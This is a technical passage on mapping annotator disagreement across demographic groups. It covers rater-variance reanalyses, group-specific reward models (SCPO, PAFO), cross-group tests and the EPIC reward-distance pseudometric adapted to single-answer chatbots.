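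Leaving out the rater term $a_i$ can make demographic effects look far more certain than they are. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people gave about 13,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. Without a rater term, people aged 25 to 29 rated comments 0.30 points lower than the reference age group on a five-point scale, with a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. Adding the term left the estimate at 0.30 but raised its standard error from 0.045 to 0.159 and its p-value to 0.06. Every other significant demographic effect also lost significance.

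Each person contributed about 50 ratings, so for estimating this age difference the 13,000 ratings are equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. The reanalysis doesn't rule out an age difference, since 262 people may be too few to detect one.

Homan and colleagues analyzed ratings of 1,340 conversations from 252 raters. The rater and conversation terms alone explained 58.8% of the variance, and adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. This increase of 1.6 percentage points understates how much demographics explain, because a person's background is the same for all their ratings and the rater term therefore already includes its effect. The added variables explain 28% by themselves, but this overstates the share due to demographics because it includes the phase of collection, which was associated with the largest differences.

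They also found that combinations of attributes mattered more than ethnicity or gender alone. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A map with one point for women and another for Asian raters would average out these differences.

### How much demographics predict

Several studies conclude that annotators' demographics have little effect on their labels. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues analysed tweets that had each been labelled as sexist or not by six annotators. They attribute about 92% of the variance in the labels to the tweets and the remaining 8% to demographics and residual error.

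Their estimates imply a different split. The variance is 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language, and a logistic model adds a fixed $\pi^2/3 \approx 3.29$ for noise, for a total of 42.85. Tweets therefore account for 79% of the total and individual annotators for 13%. The 92% is the combined share of tweets, annotators and language, and the remaining 8% is the noise term, which doesn't measure demographics. The tweet still clearly mattered far more than who was reading it.

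That may not hold for preference pairs. Most people would agree on how to label a tweet that is a crude insult or a harmless remark, but their tastes may differ more when they compare two competent answers to the same prompt. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people chose between two stories, one by a reasoning model and one by a base model. The variance between annotators exceeded the variance between pairs in 12 of 18 combinations of models and questions.

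Groups may account for only a small share even when annotators account for a large one. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a language model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES-350. Its output layer had the same design as a reward model's. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number.

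When the model had seen other ratings by the same annotators, demographics improved its predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. For annotators it had never seen, demographics made almost no difference. The small gain in the first test came mostly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, which suggests that the model was using the profile to identify the annotator. But all the annotators were in the United States, and the profiles left out politics and religion, which may divide people more.

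Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They gave language models the demographic profiles of annotators in DICES, D3 (under its later name, D3CODE) and POPQUORN, and asked the models to reason about how each profile might affect the person's judgement. Without extra training, the models' balanced accuracy on individual judgements barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.8%. But the mean squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.235 for predictions averaged over each group, and from 0.191 to 0.128 for predictions averaged over the whole population.

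The two studies are compatible, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. Wang and colleagues show that, when a model predicts the average judgement of $n$ people,

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{avoidable error} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual judgements that demographics can't explain. Suppose 45% of group A and 35% of group B find a text offensive. A model that predicts 40% for both is 5 points off each time, which is an avoidable squared error of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. For a single person, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.24, so knowing the group reduces the total error by only 1%. For the average of 25 people the reduction is 21%, and for 100 people it is 51%. Accuracy on individuals doesn't improve at all, because "not offensive" remains the best guess for everyone.

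The same reasoning applies to the small effects in the raw data. Wang and colleagues found that no single attribute explains more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same text, and in DICES none explains more than 1.7%. Pairs of people from the same group agree at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. Because this gap is a squared difference, it implies a typical difference of about $\sqrt{0.031} \approx 18$ points between groups of equal size. Chance has probably inflated this figure, since it is the largest of several comparisons, but even half that difference would be worth mapping.

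The gain in predicting the whole population's judgement is weaker evidence of group differences, because the population's average judgement is the same whichever annotator's profile a model receives. Wang and colleagues found that the profiles mainly stopped models from assuming too much consensus. Without profiles, the models estimated that fewer than a tenth of people would be offended for 37% of texts. With profiles and reasoning, this fell to 26%, compared with a true figure of 17%.

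Their test of the interaction between group and text is more relevant to reward models. They removed each group's general tendency to find things offensive and checked whether the models predicted the direction of what was left. Untrained models that reasoned about demographics beat chance by less than 4 percentage points. These models had to guess a group's reactions from a description. A group reward model learns from the group's actual judgements, so it may do better.

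### Group distances without a reward model

With replicated ratings, a researcher can compute distances between groups without a reward model. For each conversation in DICES-350, the researcher calculates the share of each group that called the reply unsafe, then squares the difference between two groups' shares. The average of these squares over all conversations is the distance between the two groups. Repeating this for every pair of groups gives a complete table of distances.

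In one conversation that Homan and colleagues describe, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the Black raters. The history of lynching is an obvious reason for the difference. But with 25 raters in one group and 23 in the other, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 80 conversations, or about four in 350.

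Small groups look further apart than they are. If a third of all Black and White people would call a certain reply unsafe, samples of 23 and 25 would typically still differ by about 14 points. The following formula subtracts this sampling error:

$$D^2_{AB} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[(\hat p_{Ai} - \hat p_{Bi})^2 - \frac{\hat p_{Ai}(1-\hat p_{Ai})}{n_A - 1} - \frac{\hat p_{Bi}(1-\hat p_{Bi})}{n_B - 1}\right].$$

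Here $\hat p_{Ai}$ is the share of group A's $n_A$ raters who called reply $i$ unsafe, and $m$ is the number of replies. The result equals the average agreement inside the two groups minus the agreement across them, so it measures the same thing as the example at the start of this section. A value that is close to zero or negative is no sign of a difference between the groups. GRASP's shuffling procedure can show how large a value chance alone would produce.

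Ratings on a scale need a different distance. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, use the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest total movement needed to turn one group's distribution of ratings into the other's. On a scale with $K$ points, let $P_k$ be the share of one group that gave a rating of $k$ or lower, and $Q_k$ the same share of the other group. The distance is then

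$$|P_1 - Q_1| + |P_2 - Q_2| + \dots + |P_{K-1} - Q_{K-1}|.$$

In one of their examples, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment about abortion laws was on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second point and two the third. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average, but their earth mover's distance is 1, meaning that ratings would have to move by one point on average to make the distributions match. Eight people are too few to conclude anything about men and women, but a reward model that gives each answer one score could not represent this kind of difference. Comparing the ratings directly can therefore show disagreement that a distance between reward models misses.

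The same method works for preference data if people from both groups judged the same answers. For Community Alignment, the researcher would count how often two people picked the same answer out of the four. A typical shared prompt has only about two right-leaning and three left-leaning Americans, but two people per group are enough to calculate agreement within each group, and averaging over hundreds of prompts can make the result informative.

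However, more prompts can't make up for too few annotators. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses a benchmark in which three annotators rated emojis that language models produced for 290 sentences. The annotators' general tendencies accounted for 29% of the variance, their differing reactions to particular sentences for 23%, and the sentences themselves for 7%. These shares are rough estimates because there were only three annotators. But by the paper's calculation, reliable results would require 27 annotators, and three would not be enough however many sentences they rated.

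Repeating the comparison on new people also helps. Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE annotators into two random halves with similar demographics and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A distance that appears in only one half is a poor reason to train two reward models.

Where a difference does hold up, reward models can estimate how the groups would judge texts that nobody has rated. They can also combine evidence from thousands of pairs that only one group saw, as in PRISM, where direct comparison is mostly impossible. But training adds noise. Researchers can check the result against replicated ratings by keeping some of the shared items out of training, scoring them with both group reward models, and comparing the models' disagreements with those of the annotators. If the models differ most on items where the two groups gave the same ratings,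 the distance between the models probably reflects something other than values.

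## Training one reward model for each group

A developer who only wants to predict each group's choices can tune each reward model separately and borrow data from other groups, but both practices change the distances used to map disagreement.

### How much the models should share

The most direct approach is to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each group's preference pairs. This is the cleanest design for a map because group A's judgements have no influence on group B's model, but it also needs the most data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) analyses a simplified reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Its bound on the error in a group's weights is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the group's number of pairs, so the bound is twice as large for a group with a quarter of the pairs.

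In an experiment with film reviews, the majority group preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred short ones. Each group had its own reward model, and a language model was then tuned to please whichever group was worse off. The minority still got worse reviews unless it made up about 20% of the population. That threshold comes from one experiment, and the number of preference pairs probably matters more than the minority's share of the population.

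Continued training needs less data from each group. The researcher starts from a pooled reward model and trains it further on one group's pairs. The pooled model already scores relevant answers above garbled ones, so the further training can focus on what is distinctive about the group. However, all the models start from the same point, and one trained on few pairs may not move far from it. A small group could then look mainstream on the map only because it supplied little data.

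A third design trains one network for all groups, with a separate output layer, or head, for each. In Mukherjee and colleagues' version, group $u$'s score is

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\, w_u.$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features from a language model, $B$ combines them into a few traits, and $w_u$ holds the weights that group $u$ gives to those traits. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. Suppose the traits are positivity and brevity, and the majority weights them 0.9 and 0.1 while the minority weights them 0.2 and 0.8. A long, glowing review with trait values of 2 and 0 scores 1.8 with the majority's weights and 0.4 with the minority's. A short, neutral review with values of 0 and 1 scores 0.1 and 0.8, so the majority prefers the long review and the minority prefers the short one.

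The network learns the traits from everyone's pairs, and only the few weights depend on a single group's data. Mukherjee and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than with separate reward models. The design has a serious limitation for a map, however, because groups can only differ on traits that the network has learned, and the largest groups have the most influence on which traits it learns. If only a small group cares about something, the network may never learn it as a trait, and the map would then tend to understate how different that group is.

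Separate fine-tuning therefore looks best for groups with many thousands of pairs, such as left-leaning and right-leaning Americans in Community Alignment. For PRISM's smaller groups, continued training is probably the practical choice, as long as every group, including the largest one in the pool, starts from the same model and gets the same amount of further training.

### What to hold equal

The reward models all need to start from the same base model and be trained with identical settings, on similar prompts and the same number of annotators and pairs. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come close to this design in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, although they tuned language models directly on preferences instead of training reward models. They drew every participant's material from one set of 1,761 prompts and answers, and used an equal number of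 ratings from each of the two groups they compared. However, each of the 1,095 participants rated only five items, so each item received about three ratings and two groups often rated different items.

Ali and colleagues also report that technical choices affected the tuned models more than the choice of group did. For example, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing each item's ratings with a majority vote. If one group's model were trained on majority votes and another's on all the ratings, the difference in method could easily have a larger effect than the difference between the groups.

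Even with identical settings, models for groups of different sizes can make different numbers of passes through their data. A thousand training steps with eight pairs each go through one group's 8,000 pairs once, but another group's 1,000 pairs eight times. In Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments, reward models were most accurate on new annotators after a single pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. After three passes, accuracy fell to 63% and 69%. The smaller group's model would therefore be more overtrained, and part of the distance between the two models would reflect that. Cutting the groups to the same number of pairs solves this problem too.

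### Why to hold out people

Test pairs should come from people left out of training, as in Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments. If individual ratings are split at random, a model can score higher by learning the habits of particular annotators. Suppose one annotator hates bulleted lists and always asks about gardening. If four fifths of her choices are in the training data, the model can learn that gardening questions call for answers without lists, and then predict the remaining fifth. Her group's accuracy goes up, although the model has learned nothing about the other members.

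Oh and colleagues accordingly put 85% of each country's PRISM participants in the training set and the other 15% in the test set. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which trains one network with components for different demographic groups, splits the data by text instead, so some annotators appear in both sets. This split tests whether a model can handle new texts, but some of the model's success may come from having trained on the same annotators. When several people rate the same answers, researchers should hold out both people and prompts, since otherwise the model may have trained on other people's ratings of the test answers.

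### Seven country models

Oh and colleagues built each of their seven country models by further training a "global model", their term for an existing reward model trained on broad preference data. Their method, SCPO, uses the global model's scores to choose which of a country's preference pairs to train on and how much weight to give each.

The first step is a filter. If $y^+$ is the answer the participant preferred and $y^-$ the one they rejected, SCPO keeps the pair only if

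$$p_{\text{glo}}(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^+) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^-)\big) < \tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, this removes every pair on which the global model agrees with the participant. The tuned version uses $\tau = 0.7$, which also keeps pairs on which the global model mildly agrees, and retains about 58% of the data. The second step multiplies each remaining pair's training loss by the weight

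$$W = \min\Big(e^{\left(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^+) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^-)\right)/\beta},\; 1\Big).$$

A pair counts almost fully if the global model slightly favours the rejected answer, but hardly at all if it strongly favours that answer. This limits the effect of careless ratings, but could also suppress a group's most distinctive views.

In one of their examples, a South African participant asked how many countries use the death penalty and preferred an answer that gave a number to one stating that a precise number was difficult to provide. The global model scored these answers −0.06 and 1.02, which gave the participant's choice a probability of only 25%. The pair passes the filter and, with $\beta = 1$, gets a weight of $e^{-1.08} \approx 0.34$. SCPO treats this choice as a distinctive South African preference, but the participant may just have wanted a straight answer.

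The table gives results averaged over the seven countries, using the smaller of the two global models. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper. If the global model is right on a share $a$ of pairs, and a country model is right on a share $b$ of all pairs and a share $c$ of the pairs the global model got wrong, then the two models rank a share $a + 2(1-a)c - b$ of the pairs differently.

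| Training on the country's pairs | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy where the global model was wrong | Pairs ranked differently from the global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% | 19% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 13% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 64% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 19% |

The last column is a crude reward distance, and it depends heavily on the training method. Trained on the same participants' judgements, the country models are 13% away from the global model with weighting and 64% away with filtering. Filtering alone teaches a model to contradict the global model, so it predicts the country's own preferences worse than chance. Plain fine-tuning is safer for mapping disagreement because it does not assume that a group's ordinary preferences are uninformative or that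 its unusual ones are suspect.

The tuned method's lead in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Oh and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no separate set for choosing $\tau$ and $\beta$, so they may have chosen values that happened to suit the test participants. With the larger global model, the tuned method averaged 61.8% accuracy, slightly below the 62.6% that this model reached without country-specific training.

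Some of the test sets were very small. The percentages for Mexico are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs, about as many as three average PRISM participants provide. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy for Mexico from 51.6% to 60.9%, the largest gain of any country, but the figure could have been quite different with other Mexican participants.

### What modest accuracy does to a distance

A group's reward model can move away from the global model without becoming more accurate. After plain fine-tuning, the South African model corrected the global model on about 9% of pairs and introduced new mistakes on about 12%. It therefore ranked about a fifth of the pairs differently but predicted South Africans' choices slightly less accurately. A map would place South Africa clearly apart from the global model, mostly because of these new mistakes.

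Two groups' reward models can also disagree when the groups themselves agree. Suppose the groups would make exactly the same choices, and each group's model correctly predicts 63% of them. If the models' mistakes were independent, the models would rank $2 \times 0.63 \times 0.37 \approx 47\%$ of the pairs differently. Models fine-tuned from the same base share many of their mistakes, so the real figure should be much lower, but we can't tell how much lower from accuracy alone.

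Shared mistakes cause the opposite problem. If both models favour the longer answer whenever they have not learned a better way to choose, they will agree on many pairs where the groups disagree. Weak models can therefore make groups look further apart or closer together than they are.

### When the groups really do disagree

A researcher can tell these cases apart by testing each group's model on every group's held-out pairs. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) report these results in *PAFO* for a majority and a minority whose preferences differ by design. They trained a reward model on both groups' pairs, which the majority dominated, then continued training it on the minority's pairs to get a minority specialist.

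Zhao and colleagues simulate all their users. In the Personal-LLM benchmark, ten existing reward models score every answer, and each of 100 users weights the ten scores randomly. The weights are drawn so that one reward model usually gets nearly all of a user's weight. The minority is the 15% of users whose preferences the others share least. In the DSP benchmark, each of 500 users prefers one of five styles. For example, a user with the "literature" style prefers a rhyming answer to a question about what a successful job hunt requires. The academic style has 60% of the users, the business style has 25%, and three minority styles have 5% each.

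| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on minority pairs | Accuracy on majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | Pooled, majority-dominated | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| Personal-LLM | Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% |
| DSP | Pooled, majority-dominated | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| DSP | Minority specialist | 82.7% | 49.4% |

Each model does better than the other on its own group's pairs. That crossover is the pattern to look for. One way to summarise it for groups $g$ and $h$ is the own-group advantage

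$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{gg} - a_{hg}) + (a_{hh} - a_{gh})\big],$$

where $a_{gh}$ is the accuracy of group $g$'s model on group $h$'s pairs. It comes to 15.6 points on Personal-LLM and 21.0 on DSP. If one group is easier to predict, both models gain on its pairs and the difference cancels out. The same goes for a model that is better than the other on everyone's pairs.

Real groups will probably show a much smaller advantage, because simulated users follow their preferences consistently and Zhao and colleagues tested the models on new choices by the same users, not on new people. They ultimately wanted one model that needs no group labels, so they merged the specialists. The merged model reached 75.0% on the Personal-LLM minority, well below the specialist's 86.7%, so a map should use the specialists.

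Accuracy also misses differences of degree. If 90% of one group and 60% of another prefer the same answer, both groups' models should rank it first, and they will be equally accurate on either group's choices. But the score gaps between the two answers should be 2.20 for the first model and 0.41 for the second. The Bradley-Terry loss differs too. On the second group's choices, the average loss would be 0.67 for that group's own model and 0.98 for the first group's model. A cross-group table should therefore report the loss as well as the accuracy.

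### People who use the rating scale differently

People use PRISM's 100-point scale in different ways. One person might rate two answers 90 and 70, while another rates the same answers 55 and 45, even though both prefer the first answer. A researcher who compared ratings across people would wrongly conclude that the first person's rejected answer was better than the second person's favourite.

*PEBS* models this by giving each annotator $j$ a personal slope $\alpha_j$ and offset $\beta_j$:

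$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j \times \text{reward score} + \beta_j + \text{noise}.$$

Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so the method blends each one with the population average. For the offset, the weight on the person's own estimate is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of offsets between people, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ is the number of ratings. In PRISM, the standard deviation is about 11 points for offsets and 23.5 for the noise, so a person's own estimate gets a weight of 56% after six ratings and 91% after fifty.

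This correction cut the typical error in predicting a person's ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points, although it made predictions worse for 28% of people. Accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 68.3%, because adding a constant to a person's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes which answer scores higher. Forming pairs only from the same person's ratings therefore removes most of the problem for a group reward model.

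The slope still matters if training uses the size of the gap between two ratings. Verhoeven and colleagues added a loss term that depended on this gap when training on PRISM. The person who gave 90 and 70 would then seem to have a stronger preference than the one who gave 55 and 45, and a group with many such people could end up with more spread-out scores. Either ignoring the gaps or ranking them within each person avoids this.

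Rating habits seem to be mostly individual. *PEBS* compared people's slopes and offsets with six traits, including age, region, education and politics. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. In a large group these habits should mostly average out, but in a group of 30 people they may not.

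### What reward models learn instead of values

A reward model may predict a group's choices well for reasons unrelated to values. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by comparing how well reward models rank the same pair when they have trained on it and when they haven't. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different selections of annotators, leaving each annotator out of five models. If the models rank a pair correctly 95% of the time after training on it, but only 40% of the time otherwise, they have mostly memorised it.

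They then checked which features of a pair predicted this behaviour, using 84 measures of each answer along with information about the annotators. These explained about half of the variation in performance on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment. The links are correlations. The main experiments used a small base model with 1 billion parameters, but a reduced set of experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model gave the same overall results.

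In PRISM, the strongest predictor of which answer a participant preferred was which of the 21 language models had written it. The reward models had no access to the language models' names but could distinguish their styles. They ranked the 21 language models in much the same order as participants did, so judging answers by style usually predicted the preferred answer, but it failed when someone preferred an answer from a less popular model.

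This could easily distort a map. If one group happened to rate more answers from a popular system with a distinctive style, its reward model might learn to favour that style more strongly. The distance to another group would then partly reflect which systems each group had been shown. Pairs from later in a PRISM conversation avoid this problem, because both answers come from the same system. But these pairs were also harder for the reward models to learn, so there may be little left to learn when the system's style can't help predict which answer people preferred.

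A different artefact appeared in Community Alignment, where one language model wrote all the answers. The reward models did much worse on new pairs from people with no education beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in the second wave of recruitment, which included hardly anyone else. The result therefore doesn't show that less educated people have distinctive preferences.

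Recruitment is therefore the more likely explanation, but the education group and the wave overlap so heavily that the data can't fully separate their effects. Only about 2% of the annotators, or about 15 people, had this level of education and joined in the first wave. If their choices resembled those of other first-wave annotators, that would support the recruitment explanation, but only weakly because the group is so small.

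The reward models also relied too much on length and on whether an answer complied with the request. Where people preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models tended to rank the pair correctly only after training on it. Every group's model is likely to learn these biases, which would make the groups look more alike.

The models did only moderately well on PRISM's politically charged pairs, in which the answers took sides on a controversial subject, whether or not they had trained on those pairs. This is to be expected of a pooled model, and it suggests that group reward models should help most on such pairs.

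### Cross-tests before measuring distances

A researcher can run the following tests as soon as the models are trained.

1. Score each group's held-out pairs with every group's model and compute the own-group advantage. If it is close to zero, the models have not learned any difference between the groups that carries over to new people. How far above zero it must be depends on how much it varies between training runs.
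2. Train a pooled model on the same number of pairs as each group model, and test it on each group's held-out pairs. If it does as well as the group's own model, the group data added nothing distinctive.
3. Repeat the first test on pairs whose answers came from the same system and have similar lengths. An advantage that disappears here probably came from style.
4. Hold out all answers by one system, train again, and test on those answers. This shows whether the models have learned anything that applies to an unfamiliar style.
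5. Compare groups within a single recruitment wave, and compare the waves with each other within a single group. If the waves differ as much as the groups do, recruitment may explain the distance.
6. Report the own-group advantage separately for contested subjects. An advantage that appears only on questions about recipes and travel is weak evidence of a disagreement about values.
7. Compare the models with an outside survey, including other groups' answers to it.

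Oh and colleagues ran part of the last test. They used GlobalOpinionQA, which records the share of people in each country who chose each answer to survey questions, and compared those shares with their models' scores for the answers. On a similarity scale where 100 is a perfect match, SCPO raised the average for four countries from 83.0 to 89.7. Chile, Mexico and Canada each improved by about nine points, while Australia slipped slightly. They left out New Zealand and Israel, where plain fine-tuning had done better on PRISM. They compared each model only with its own country's answers, so they didn't test whether, for example, the Chilean model matches Chilean answers better than Mexican ones. The improvement may mean only that training made the models better at predicting surveys in general.

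## Choosing a distance between reward models

A useful distance between two group reward models first removes whatever in their scores has nothing to do with preferences, then compares the rest. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why averaging the absolute differences between the models' scores on the same answers can fail in both directions. Multiplying a model's scores by 100 puts them far from the originals without changing any preference. Dividing the scores of two completely opposed models by 100 brings the scores close together, but the models remain just as opposed.

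### What preference data leave open

Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't determine how high the scores on one prompt should be relative to another. For example, they don't show whether a good condolence message should score higher than a good recipe. Adding an arbitrary constant $f(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ therefore doesn't change any predicted choice.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to tune language models on preferences without a separate reward model, proves that these constants don't change the best chatbot either. Adding a constant multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

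More data of the same kind would not help. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) relies on a theorem that people's exact choice probabilities determine the scores up to one added constant, provided that people compare every option with every other. Annotators compare answers only within a prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. This is harmless for training a chatbot. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) counts a preference model as identifiable if unlimited data would reveal a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one, and comparisons within prompts meet that standard.

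Scale is a harder case. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each score gap corresponds to one choice probability, so in theory annotators' choices determine the scale too, but in practice it also depends on how the model was trained. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), an evaluation of 27 reward models, treats the scale as arbitrary and warns against comparing average score gaps across models.

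Identical training settings make the scales of group reward models more comparable, but careless annotators can still distort them. Suppose careful members of a group pick one answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20. If a fifth of the group's judgements are random guesses, the share drops to 82% and the gap to 1.52, so the group's preference looks weaker than it is.

### EPIC

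Mathematicians call the kind of distance needed here a pseudometric. It has three properties:

- The distance from any model to itself is 0.
- The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.
- The distance from A to B is never longer than the detour through a third model C (the triangle inequality).

An ordinary metric also requires that only identical models have distance 0. A pseudometric drops this requirement, so two models whose rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt can have distance 0.

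If groups are drawn as points on a map, the distances between them must satisfy the triangle inequality, but some natural measures violate it. Suppose model C has a correlation of 0.71 with both A and B, while A and B are uncorrelated. If distance is 1 minus the correlation, C is 0.29 from each of them, but A and B are 1.00 apart, which is impossible on a map.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proposes a distance called EPIC, which is a pseudometric. The paper deals with agents that act repeatedly, such as robots. In state $s$, the agent takes action $a$, moves to state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards.

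Rewards of this kind have a freedom similar to the constant per prompt, known as potential shaping. A designer can give every state a potential $\Phi$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. The agent then gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so the best behaviour stays the same.

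EPIC first converts each reward function to a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently. If shaping has lowered the reward for every move out of $s$, it has lowered the average $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the effect. The term with $s'$ does the same for the state that the agent enters, and the last term removes any overall constant.

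The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution, a chosen set of situations. The EPIC distance is then

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying one model's scores by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The distance is sensitive to small departures from perfect correlation. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.10, and 0.92 gives 0.20.

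*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* also proves a link to behaviour. Let $G_A(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns according to A. If an agent follows B's best policy $\pi_B^*$ instead of A's best policy $\pi_A^*$, its loss by A's standards, called regret, satisfies

$$G_A(\pi_A^*) - G_A(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_B),$$

where $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the overall size of A's rewards. The number $K$ comes from a condition on coverage. Whatever either policy does with some probability, the coverage distribution must include with at least $1/K$ of that probability. If it leaves out something that one of the policies does, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee disappears.

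The evidence that EPIC distance predicts behaviour is mixed. In the EPIC paper's own test in a simulated maze, a reward function learned from preference comparisons was 0.07 from the true reward. Agents trained on it scored −5.6 on average, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Two reward functions learned by another method were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and their agents scored −27 and −31.

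*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports almost no rank correlation between a reward's distance from the reference reward and the trained agent's success in two sets of simulated robotics tasks (−0.08 in one and +0.08 in the other). One likely reason is that quite different rewards can teach the same task, so a large distance need not mean different behaviour. Researchers still use EPIC to compare reward functions directly. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, fine-tuning moved image-based reward models closer to the true rewards.

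### When there is only one answer to score

EPIC becomes much simpler for a chatbot that gives a single answer. The following derivation is not in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, but it follows from the paper's formula. The prompt $x$ is the state and the answer $y$ is the action. Nothing happens after the answer, so we can set $\gamma = 0$, which removes two of the three correction terms:

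$$C(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_Y\big[r(x,Y)\big].$$

Canonicalising now means subtracting each prompt's mean score, which removes the constant $f(x)$ exactly. EPIC needs one adjustment for text, because it draws its random actions from the same distribution in every state, which would mean scoring answers unrelated to the prompt. It makes more sense to average only over answers to that prompt, and the constant still cancels.

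If every prompt has the same number of answers, the correlation between these centred scores can also be written as

$$\rho = \frac{\sum g_A\,g_B}{\sqrt{\sum g_A^2\,\sum g_B^2}},$$

where the sums run over all pairs of answers to the same prompt, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gaps that the two models leave between the answers in a pair. The distance therefore depends only on the score gaps, which are also all that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Each prompt needs at least two answers, because subtracting the mean of a single score always leaves 0.

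### Three models, two prompts

Suppose that three reward models score three answers to each of two prompts:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 1, centred | Prompt 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 3 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| B | 10, 6, 2 | 1, 5, 9 | 4, 0, −4 | −4, 0, 4 |
| C | 10, 11, 9 | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |

For A and C, multiplying the centred scores answer by answer gives 0, 0 and 1 on the first prompt and 1, 0 and 1 on the second, for a total of 3. The squares of each model's centred scores add up to 4. The correlation is therefore $3/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.75$, and the distance is $\sqrt{0.25/2} \approx 0.35$. The other pairs work the same way:

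| Measure | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance (centred scores) | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Same formula without centring | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Answer pairs ranked oppositely | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Kendall's tau | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

Without centring, the three distances reverse order. A and C rank each prompt's answers almost identically, but A scores the second prompt's answers higher than the first's, while C scores them much lower. The uncentred correlation mostly reflects this meaningless difference in level. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* includes an uncentred measure as a baseline and shows that when the starting state varies, as prompts do, suitable constants can push the distance toward 0 or 1 for any two reward functions.

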